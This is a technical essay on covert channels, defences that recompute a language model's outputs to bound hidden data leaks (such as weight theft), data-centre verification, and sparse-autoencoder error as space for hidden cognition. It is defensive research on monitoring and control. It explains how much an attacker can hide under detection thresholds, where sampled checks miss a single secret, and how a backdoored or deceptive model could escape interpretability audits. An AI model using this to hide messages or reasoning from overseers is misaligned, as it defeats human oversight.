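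Whatever the inputs, each output looks like a fair coin flip, and any two outputs look independent. With inputs 01, for example, the first two outputs are both 0 in the combinations 000 and 001, which have a total probability of 13/72 + 5/72 = 1/4. Every other pair of values also has probability 1/4. The signal is in the parity of all three outputs, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

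| Secret inputs | Probability of an odd number of 1s |
|---|---|
| 00 | 11/14 ≈ 0.786 |
| 01 | 5/18 ≈ 0.278 |
| 10 | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| 11 | 7/8 = 0.875 |

All combinations with the same parity are equally likely, so the parity contains everything that the outputs reveal about the inputs.

If a sender uses inputs 01 and 11 equally often, the overall probability of odd parity is 0.576, which gives an entropy of 0.983 bits. For someone who knows the inputs, the entropy is 0.852 bits when they are 01 and 0.544 when they are 11, or 0.698 on average. The leak is the difference, 0.983 − 0.698 = 0.285 bits per tick. The best mix of inputs raises it only to 0.286. At that rate, a 64-bit key would leak in about 225 ticks.

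The National Computer Security Center had suggested adding the capacities of parallel channels. Here each of the three outputs has zero capacity, so the sum is zero. Such a sum is an upper limit for independent channels, but not for channels whose outputs a receiver can usefully compare.

### Complete sets and the conservation law

Browne imagined two analysts examining this system. Analyst A lists many channels, some of which monitor two outputs at once, but none includes the second output. Analyst B's list is shorter and contains only simple channels, but it covers all three outputs. Every channel on both lists has zero capacity, but only B's list is complete in Browne's sense.

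A set of channels is complete if observing all of them together reveals as much about the secrets as observing the system's entire output. An analyst with a complete set can stop searching for channels, because adding more cannot increase the leak. The analyst still has to calculate how much the whole set leaks.

Browne's test for completeness is an equation he called the entropy conservation law:

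output uncertainty = covert-channel uncertainty + noise.

The uncertainty is that of a "fully informed onlooker", who knows everything their clearance allows, may also know some secrets, and has watched every output. The noise term is the remaining uncertainty about the output for someone who knows what the channels carried but has no secret information. A set is complete if and only if the equation holds for every such onlooker.

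In the example above, an onlooker who knows the inputs has 2.698 bits of uncertainty about the output per tick, with 0.698 bits for the parity and 2 bits for the choice among the four combinations with that parity. The equation gives these results for three possible lists.

| Channels on the list | Channel uncertainty | Noise term | Sum | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third outputs | 2.000 | 0.983 | 2.983 | No |
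| All three outputs | 2.698 | 0 | 2.698 | Yes |
| Parity only | 0.698 | 2.000 | 2.698 | Yes |

An analyst with the first list would dismiss 0.983 bits of variation in the second output as noise, but someone who knew the inputs would find only 0.698 bits of uncertainty in that output. The difference, 0.285 bits, is the leak that the analyst missed.

The two complete lists attribute very different amounts to noise. Browne acknowledged that the noise term is not unique. He preferred sets that attribute more of the output to noise, but had no theory for choosing among them. He also admitted that for an arbitrary system there might be no easy way to test completeness or find a missing channel, and advised engineers to design systems in which a complete set would be obvious. For incomplete sets, he suggested using the discrepancy to measure how much was missing, and hoped for a "Remainder Theorem"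 that would put an upper bound on it. He did not prove such a theorem, which would be close to what interpretability needs.

### Consequences for a neural network

Browne wrote about computer systems that handle secret data, so applying his results to neural networks is an extrapolation. Under his law, a deterministic system has no noise to explain its output, so any uncertainty must come from the channels. A transformer's activations are also determined by its weights and the tokens it has read, apart from small rounding differences between runs, so a residual that looks random is still a function of the input.

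An analyst therefore needs a reason to treat part of the residual as noise. One would be that replacing that part with random values leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, although this would cover only the inputs tested. A residual that is a function of the input is not necessarily dangerous either, since the random layers of Hänni and colleagues also contain readable information that nothing uses.

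Completeness is easy to achieve in a network, because the explained features and the unexplained residual add up to the whole activation. Together they form a complete set, like Analyst B's list. Measuring what they carry jointly is difficult. Information theorists use the term "synergy" for information that is available only from a combination of sources. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) illustrates synergy with a bit that is combined with a random bit. The result and the random bit together reveal the original, but neither does so alone.

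Synergy also occurs in trained language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured it between pairs of attention heads in models including Gemma 3 4B and found the most in the middle layers. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the measurements covered only pairs because analyzing all the heads together is intractable. Pairwise tests could not detect the signal in Browne's system. Checking every group of three dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream would require about 75 million tests, and a signal spread over four dimensions could still go undetected.

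A secret bit can be spread across any number of outputs and still be fully recoverable, which limits how far Browne could be right in suspecting that a signal hidden across many outputs must be weak. If every output except the last is a fair coin toss, and the last is set so that the parity of all of them equals the secret bit, then any group that omits at least one output reveals nothing about the bit, while all the outputs together reveal it completely. One bit is enough for some harms, even though it becomes a smaller share of what the outputs could carry as their number grows.

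Interpretability researchers can intervene on a model, whereas Browne's analysts only observed outputs. Replacing any one of his three outputs with a coin toss would destroy the signal, so a test of whatever depended on that signal could reveal the change. In the language-model experiments, removing highly synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks disproportionately, compared with removing heads whose information was mostly redundant. But removing components one at a time can miss a signal that two of them duplicate, because removing either copy may change nothing. Observing components individually can also miss signals in their combination.

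## Limiting hidden information in a language model's outputs

A cap on outgoing data does little to protect the weights of a busy AI service. Such a service can produce about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a large model. An attacker who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, and a cap low enough to prevent this would also cut off customers.

Reading the answers would not reliably expose the theft. Cryptographers proved in 2002 that, if secure encryption is possible, someone can hide messages in text that no practical test can distinguish from ordinary text. How much they can hide depends on how unpredictable ordinary text is. In November 2025 researchers proposed a defence that makes ordinary text almost completely predictable to the defender, and calculated how much an attacker could still hide.

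### Recomputing the answers

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program called the sampler then picks one using pseudorandom numbers, which all follow from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the process. The defence uses this in four steps:

1. A trusted system logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed.
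2. An isolated machine takes a random sample of the logged answers and runs a trusted copy of the model on them.
3. The machine estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token with that seed.
4. It flags unlikely tokens for the company's security team to investigate.

The machine reads the logged text and computes which token should have come next at each position. It doesn't write new answers, because one different token could change everything after it. Reading the logged text also takes less computing than writing the answer did.

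An attacker has room to hide information only because computers don't always give identical results, so even honest tokens sometimes fail to match. Results vary because computers round numbers after each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. AI processors add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling.

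These differences rarely change the chosen token. Suppose the sampler lays the tokens along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at the position of the pseudorandom number. If "cat" covers the line from 0 to 0.620 and "dog" from 0.620 to 0.950, the number 0.3 selects "cat" regardless of rounding. The number 0.6199 also selects "cat", but a slight difference in rounding could move the boundary to 0.6198 and change the choice to "dog". The machine would accept only "cat" for 0.3, but either word for 0.6199.

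The designers of the defence found that more than 98% of tokens match exactly when someone repeats the computation with the same seed, even on different hardware. They also sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of positions, all the answers that had agreed up to that point continued with the same token. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model they ran themselves, the figure was 99.8%.

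Unlike the noise in a Gaussian channel, rounding noise helps the attacker, because it obliges the defender to accept more than one token.

### A limit for a single answer

The main theorem concerns an attacker who tries to send a secret of n random bits in an answer of ℓ tokens. The defender calculates the probability of the whole answer under honest computation with the logged seed, and flags it if its surprise, −log₂ of that probability, averages more than τ bits per token. An attacker who avoids detection can then convey the secret with a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of guessing it blindly and

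ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ.

Every answer that passes has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ), and probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) answers pass. The receiver can therefore distinguish at most 2^(ℓτ) of the 2ⁿ possible secrets. With a threshold of τ = 0.1 bits per token, an answer of ℓ = 500 tokens can convey at most 50 bits, so the receiver would recover a 64-bit key with a probability of at most about 1 in 16,000. With 1,000 tokens, the limit rises to 100 bits, which is too high to protect the key.

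This limit, like capacity, holds for every code, even if the receiver knows the seed and has a copy of the model. It also applies to a single message of known length, which capacity does not, so an organization could use it with Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion.

The theorem also gives an upper bound on how often the defender flags honest answers, but the bound is of little use. It is |T|^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ), where |T| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the bound is below 1 only if the threshold τ exceeds 17.2 bits per token, which is the most a token can carry. At lower thresholds, only experiments can determine the false-positive rate.

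The designers derived a smaller limit for a receiver who does not know the seed. They assumed that rounding leaves a choice of two tokens at 2% of positions and no choice elsewhere. The limit is then slightly more than 0.02 bits per token, provided the attacker cannot try many alternative answers. They also stated a theorem for a stricter arrangement and described it as stronger. Its printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token under the same assumption, so the formula appears to contain an error.

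### How much remained in tests

The designers tested four open models on 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. They applied thresholds to individual tokens instead of whole answers.

Their scores were imperfect. About 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the worst possible score, so the designers also considered how highly the model had ranked each token before the random draw. They called a token with a bad score suspicious if it was among the model's top choices and dangerous if it was not. If the top choices are the eight highest-ranked tokens, a suspicious token can convey at most 3 bits. The designers counted a dangerous token as conveying the full 17 or so bits.

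For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the defence left an attacker less than 0.5% of the 17 bits that an unrestricted token could carry, with a false-positive rate below 0.01%. The designers concluded that stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long, so a two-day theft would take over a year. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) converts the 0.5% to about 0.1 bits per token.

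The false-positive rate is the share of honest tokens that the defence classes as dangerous. The designers allowed up to another 0.5% of honest tokens to be classed as suspicious. An appendix to their paper gives a rate of 0.1% with less than 1 bit per token, but only to illustrate the trade-off. Even at 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a token classed as dangerous if the errors were independent, so a company could not treat every such answer as an attack.

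The factor of 200 also overstates the defence's benefit, because it is measured against an attacker who uses all 17 bits. That attacker would produce gibberish, which is easy to detect without recomputing anything. If an attacker could hide 1 bit per token in plausible text, the defence would slow the theft only tenfold. The designers also acknowledged that a determined attacker might find prompts that leave more room for hidden information than the ones they tested.

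Whether 0.1 bits per token is low enough depends on how many tokens leave the data center. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. If the cluster ran at full capacity and an attacker controlled every answer, it could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 2,560 tokens, or a few pages of text.

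A short secret might not need to be well hidden, because the limit applies only to answers that the defender checks. If 1% of answers contain stolen data, checking 460 random answers gives a 99% chance of catching at least one. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs millions of answers, but a single answer containing a key would probably go unchecked. The defender could close this gap by checking every answer before sending it, but that would cost much more.

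The defence also depends on trustworthy logs, an uncompromised checking machine, a sample that the attacker cannot predict, and there being no other way to get information out. In describing the threat, the designers allow outside attackers to set the seeds, but in an appendix they assume that nobody can influence the seeds and warn that the guarantees are much weaker if someone can.

### Removing the rounding noise

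The allowance for rounding may be unnecessary. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when they used the same type of processor, software, number format, division of work among processors and batch size (the number of requests handled together). Of these, only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the server would have to log one extra number per step. Some models with compressed integer weights were exceptions because their software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

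Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary computers and imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA processors. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. An auditor could therefore check the results without owning the same hardware. The program does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most frontier models. It does not cover training either.

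Exact recomputation reduces the capacity for hidden information in a checked answer from 0.1 bits per token to zero, because any mismatch fails the check. Checking only a sample of the records can still miss false ones. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

### Verifying agreements between rivals

The same approach could help enforce agreements about what a data centre may compute. Suppose two rival countries agree not to train certain models. One country could secretly train such a model on monitored computers, but it would have to get the results out to use the model elsewhere.

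*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes routing all traffic through a device that records cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints that keep the traffic confidential but prevent the operator from changing the record later. An inspector would periodically pick a random output, and the operator would have to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A token that the computation predicts with probability p contains −log₂ p bits of surprise, or 1 bit at 50% and 0.014 bits at 99%. The less surprise an output contains, the less information from a secret project it can carry. Like Browne's conservation law, this test compares the whole output with a declared account of where it came from.

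The operator would not want to reveal its model or its customers' data to the inspector. The proposal offers three solutions. The operator could recompute the output in an enclosure that the inspector controls, the inspector could recompute it in an enclosure that the operator controls, or the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

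Recomputing the text does not reveal information hidden in the timing of messages or in the technical fields attached to them. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that overwrites those fields with random values that both parties help generate, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. They also estimated what hidden information could still get through without further measures.

| Remaining channel | Estimated limit | Further measure |
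|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens, with approximate recomputation | 40 million bits per second for the cluster | Exact recomputation |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond period | About 1,900 bits per second for one fast link | A fixed number of packets |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day for the cluster | Screening for unusual failure rates |

The order of packets could carry much more hidden information than the number of packets, so the gateway would also have to put them in a standard order. These calculations are for a device that nobody has built yet.

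Hidden hardware could bypass the gateway by sending signals through radio waves, sound, power cables or cooling water. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes metal enclosures, filters, jammers, sensors and random inspections. It relies on the version of Shannon's formula for signals that vary over time. To keep a one-gigahertz-wide radio band below 1,000 bits per second, the signal that gets through must have less than a millionth of the jamming noise's power.

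The proposal accepts a leak of a few thousand bits per second because blocking the leak entirely would be far more expensive. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take over three years. The equipment might cost less than 1% as much as the computers it protects, although this estimate is based on three weeks of research and no prototype.

These designers derive the acceptable leak rate from the harm they want to prevent, which the Orange Book does not do. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya accepts small leaks from the main servers but not from the room where auditors recompute samples. In that room, the inspector's own programmable machines would handle the operator's weights and customer data, so even a few leaked bits could matter.

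None of these limits restricts what happens inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit from leaving is probably futile, and they identify the remaining risk as secret computation that needs to send out only a tiny result. Inspectors would need other evidence to limit the computation itself, and electricity use is one candidate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much secret work could fit within a measured power draw. An inspector can repeat the declared work to measure its energy use. However, the operator chooses the number format and data for the secret work, so the inspector cannot measure how much energy each secret operation takes.

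### The model as its own reference

A defender can limit the hidden information in a model's outputs because they can record everything that crosses a known boundary and use the model itself to determine what should have crossed it. An interpretability researcher can also record everything that crosses a given layer of a transformer, but has no independent way to determine what the unexplained residual there should contain.

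Using the model as the reference makes the limit tight, but the limit then doesn't apply to anything the model itself does. In the earlier example of a coding assistant that plants a security flaw for one company, the trusted copy has the same weights, so it contains the same hidden process and reproduces the flaw token for token. Exact recomputation would find no unexplained information. The method can detect what a compromised server adds to a model's answers, but it passes the model's own answers even when they are harmful. For the same reason, the designers of the 2025 defence exclude distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the original's genuine answers, and note that it requires entirely different defences.

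To limit hidden cognition in this way, an analyst would need to compare the model's outputs with those of a reference that lacks the hidden cognition. One option is a simpler network built only from features the analyst has identified. It would predict the original model's outputs less accurately than a second copy of the model would, and some of its errors would come from harmless computation that the features fail to capture.

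## The error left by sparse autoencoders

An analyst can make a rough reference of this kind by replacing a model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and running the later layers as usual. The later layers then receive only what the autoencoder's features capture. The part of the activations that the reconstruction misses is the error, which some researchers call dark matter.

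### Training and scoring an autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, setting negative strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths).

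The first term penalizes errors, the second favours using few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, an autoencoder with a large dictionary could copy the vector perfectly while explaining nothing about it.

The penalty also pushes every strength toward zero, which makes reconstructions too small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a design called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

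Researchers usually measure the size of the error by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). This is the average squared length of the error divided by the variance of the activations, which is their average squared distance from their mean. In the earlier example, the error (0.2, −0.1) has a squared length of 0.05. If that were the average and the activations had a variance of 0.5, the FVU would be 10%. An autoencoder that always output the mean activation would have an FVU of 100%.

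Another score, loss recovered, measures the effect on the model's predictions. A language model's loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next. The researcher measures the loss with the original activations, with the reconstructions, and with the activations set to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor autoencoder scores well by comparison. If the loss is 2.0 originally, 12.0 with zeros, and 2.2 with reconstructions, the score is 98%.

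Gao and colleagues at OpenAI obtained almost exactly this score for GPT-4. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when they inserted its reconstructions into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Gao and colleagues also examined whether larger dictionaries would eventually remove the error. The error fell smoothly as the dictionary grew, but the curve fitted much better when they included a constant that growth would not remove. In their formula for GPT-4, this constant is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k), where k is the number of active features. It is about 20% of the variance when k is 32 and 18% when k is 128. The formula applies only when k is small, since an autoencoder with as many active features as dimensions can reconstruct anything. They had not been sure there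 would be such a constant, and suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise or other structure that sparse features cannot represent.

### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error directly in the smaller open models Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and ignored the start of each passage, which is easier for autoencoders to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of them to fit linear regressions, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of an activation's components, and tested the predictions on the rest.

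One regression predicted the squared length of the error and explained between 70% and 95% of its variance, with weaker results in the first and last few layers. Another predicted the whole error vector, including its direction, and explained between 15% and 72% of the variance. It did worse for autoencoders with larger dictionaries or more active features.

A likely reason for this success is that the dictionaries lack some features. If an autoencoder has no feature for legal citations, for example, the whole legal-citation component of an activation ends up in the error, where a linear regression can recover it. A larger dictionary might include the feature and so remove that part of the error.

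Predictable error can still be harmful. The error is the activation minus a fixed function of the activation, so some formula always predicts it perfectly, and the regressions tested only whether a simple formula could. Later layers can read the linearly predictable part at least as easily as a regression can, so the result does not reduce the amount of information the error could carry.

Engels and colleagues called the part of the error that the regression missed the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, its share of the activations' variance stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed. It shrank somewhat in the other layers they examined. If the trend in the middle layers continues, larger dictionaries alone will never remove the nonlinear error.

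They proposed that the error comes from three sources: features missing from the dictionary, a dense component of the activations that no small set of features can represent, and mistakes the autoencoder makes with features it has. They suspected that the nonlinear error consists mostly of these mistakes. To test this, they built artificial activations from known features and added noise either to the activations or to the reconstructions. Their estimate of the autoencoder's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstructions and only 0.14 with the noise in the activations. But a similar test on vectors built from random directions did not work as expected, so the result depends on how well the artificial activations resemble real ones.

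Engels and colleagues found other differences between the two parts. They trained a new autoencoder on each, and the one for the nonlinear error left more of the variance unexplained (59%, versus 54% for the linear error) and had features that were harder to interpret. They also replaced the encoder of an existing autoencoder with a slower search for the best combination of features. This reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

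If the nonlinear error does come from mistakes about known features, it is less worrying than a missing concept. It could still carry information, such as the varying strength of "legal text" in the earlier example. The cause of the constant in the scaling curves is also unsettled. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that approximating curved structures in activation space more finely can require more features without creating a permanent floor on the error.

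### How much the error affects predictions

Later layers respond to both the linear and the nonlinear part of the error. Engels and colleagues added each part separately back to the reconstruction, using autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part.

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called these reconstruction errors pathological. If autoencoders systematically lose the information that most affects the model's predictions, a small FVU is weak evidence that they have missed little of importance.

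The random comparison may have been too weak, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random direction may mostly change things that later layers make little use of. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, tried a more realistic comparison by moving each original activation toward a random one drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. This also subtracted some of the original activation, which turned out to have a large effect of its own. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in the result.

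Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected the problem by moving each activation along the difference between two unrelated activations. Over about 2 million tokens, these changes generally affected predictions about as much as autoencoder errors of the same size. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the gap varied considerably between layers.

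On this evidence, at least in GPT-2, an autoencoder error disturbs the model about as much as a shift of the same size between real activations, as one would expect if the error contained ordinary content that the model uses. The errors are not unusually destructive, but they are not like random noise either.

### An illustrative capacity

The Gaussian formula can convert an FVU into bits once the analyst has chosen a noise floor. Gemma 2 9B has a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. Suppose its activations have a variance of 1 in every dimension, an autoencoder leaves 10% of that variance unexplained in each, and later layers cannot detect a signal reliably below noise with 0.1% of the variance. The error then has 100 times the power of the noise, and its capacity is

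C = 3,584 × ½ log₂(1 + 0.1/0.001) ≈ 11,900 bits per token.

With an FVU of 1%, the ratio falls to 10 and the capacity to about 6,200 bits per token. This tenfold reduction in FVU cuts the capacity by less than half, because capacity depends on the logarithm of the power. The choice of noise floor affects the capacity as much as the quality of the autoencoder does.

| FVU | Noise floor at 1% of variance | Noise floor at 0.1% | Noise floor at 0.01% |
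|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,200 bits | 11,900 bits | 17,900 bits |
| 1% | 1,800 bits | 6,200 bits | 11,900 bits |
| 0.1% | 250 bits | 1,800 bits | 6,200 bits |

With a noise floor of 0.1%, the FVU would have to fall to about 0.00004% before the capacity dropped below 1 bit per token, the amount that triggered the planted security flaw in the earlier example.

The number of dimensions is the only figure in this calculation that comes from Gemma. The two FVUs are round numbers, and the noise floor and the even spread of the error are made up. An analyst could fairly easily replace the even spread with a measurement by computing the variance of the error in each direction from the same activations that give the FVU. If the noise is evenly spread, using the measured variances can only lower the bound. For example, if all the error in the first calculation were in a tenth of the dimensions, the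 capacity would be about 1,800 bits instead of 11,900.

The noise floor is harder to replace. The analyst would have to move activations further and further in each direction and record the distance at which later computation starts to change. The capacity would then be the sum of ½ log₂(1 + Pᵢ/Nᵢ) over all directions, where Pᵢ is the power of the error in direction i and Nᵢ is the noise floor in that direction.

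Heimersheim and Mendel's experiments suggest how large the noise floor could be. When they rotated real activations at an early layer of GPT-2, the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A rotation of that size moves a vector by about two-thirds of its length. Using that distance as the noise floor in every direction would reduce the 11,900 bits to about 500. This would be risky, because the predictions still changed slightly at smaller angles, and because a bound has to hold in the model's most sensitive directions as well as in typical ones.

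Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found no such plateaus around artificial activations assembled from autoencoder features. A floor measured on real activations may therefore not apply once an analyst replaces them with reconstructions. They left the search for thresholds below which the output does not respond to future work.

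Even a measured floor would differ from Gaussian noise, because a plateau suppresses a small signal the same way every time, rather than obscuring it at random, and may let it through near a boundary. Gaussian noise lets through the least information of any noise with the same power, so the capacity could be higher with another kind of noise. But the formula assumes a sender who can choose any error of the given power. The real error is a fixed function of the text the model has read, so it may carry far less information than the formula allows.

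### Why average scores miss rare behaviour

FVU and loss recovered are averages over many tokens, so a process that is rarely active has little effect on them. Suppose an autoencoder has an FVU of 10%, and a hidden process makes the squared error ten times as large on one token in a million. The average rises to 10.00009%. The process would have a similarly small effect on the average loss, even if it completely changed the model's answer each time.

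The process might also never be active in the test data. If its trigger appeared in one document in 1,000, a sample of 300 independent documents would have only a 26% chance of including it. Three hundred passages were enough for Engels and colleagues to study typical errors, but an analyst looking for a rare trigger would need far more text or some idea of what the trigger was.

Training also favours common features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features appeared in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All had similar strengths, so the rarest contributed about 20,000 times less variance than the most common.

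Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features. A feature for a rarely used hidden objective would be among those it is least likely to learn.

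Larger autoencoders may not help with the texts that matter. Engels and colleagues found that small and large autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. An analyst can see which tokens these are and examine them. But a process that produced only an average-sized error would not stand out, and such a process could lie in a combination of dimensions that look harmless separately, like the parity signal in Browne's system.

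A worst-case limit would avoid the problem of averages. Ladner and Althoff's certificates give worst-case limits, but each covers only the region around one sentence and its paraphrases.

### Good scores with the wrong features

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even an error of zero does not guarantee that an autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses. If an activation only moves up and down, for example, an autoencoder can represent "up" with one feature that points almost left and another that points almost right, each tilted slightly upward. Their sideways parts cancel, and the reconstruction is perfect. A second autoencoder can do the same with features that point almost forward and almost backward. The two autoencoders' features have almost nothing in common, and none of them points in a direction in which the activation moves.

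Korznikov and colleagues tested how far this problem extends to language models by training deliberately restricted autoencoders. They fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values, or kept the directions close to random starting points. On the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones.

| Measure | Handicapped autoencoders | Normal autoencoders |
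|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is somewhat less damning than it looks. Under the mildest handicap, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves considerable room for learning in a space of thousands of dimensions. But the scores clearly cannot distinguish a dictionary of the model's real concepts from a much more arbitrary one.

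Other experiments have had similar results. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, autoencoders often score about as well on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, for a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped falling after about 20 passes through the data, but autoencoders trained from different random starts kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes. Stopping when the error levelled off would therefore produce a dictionary that depended largely on its random start.

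These results weaken any safety argument based only on the size of the error, because hidden cognition could also be in reconstructed features that have misleading labels.

### A comparison with plain probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoder features were good enough for a practical safety task, recognizing prompts from users who intend harm. They compared the features with linear probes. A linear probe is a single direction that researchers fit to labelled examples, so they need to know what they are looking for.

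They trained on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested on 3,850 from other collections, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). The linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 at separating harmful from harmless prompts in the unfamiliar set. The best single autoencoder feature did worse. Combinations of five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar kinds of prompt but did not transfer as well to new ones. The team had expected the combinations to transfer better, because a few meaningful features should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

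They also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. On unfamiliar prompts, these scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the team adapted the autoencoder to chat data. So the error contained some of the usable information about harmful intent. The loss was small, but the concept matters for safety, and the model represented it clearly enough for a simple probe to find.

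*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a broader comparison. Across 113 classification tasks, from recognizing the names of basketball players to judging the mood of tweets, classifiers that used autoencoder features did not outperform simpler ones.

After these and other negative results, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave research on autoencoders a lower priority. Sam Marks, who worked on an auditing experiment at Anthropic, thought the probing results were weak evidence about autoencoders themselves. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that transfer better than a linear probe. Smith's team partly agreed, and came to doubt its original reasons for expecting an advantage from autoencoders. Marks's objection applies to the comparison between features and probes, but does not account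 for the information missing from the reconstructions.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that autoencoders are weak at detecting concepts a researcher can already name but useful for finding ones the researcher has not thought of. In DeepMind's project, for example, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected its data, which also improved the linear probes. Finding unanticipated concepts is more relevant to hidden cognition than the classification tasks are, but it does not provide an estimate of how much remains undiscovered.

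### Finding an objective and ruling one out

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, considers this gap fundamental. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways of checking whether a superintelligent system is safe, and he recommends interpretability as one defence among several. One of his reasons is that researchers can find evidence of a deceptive mechanism but can't easily prove there isn't one. If they find none, they may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

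If "understanding" means explained variance, understanding 99.99% of Gemma would still leave room for about 250 bits per token, according to the illustrative calculation with a noise floor of 0.1%.

A reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Nanda replied that reconstructions could still "smuggle in lots of things" through the exact strengths of features, or through features that do not quite mean what researchers think. He allowed that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, but he doubted that such a thorough understanding was achievable. He also worried that many pieces that make sense individually could combine into something nobody had anticipated.

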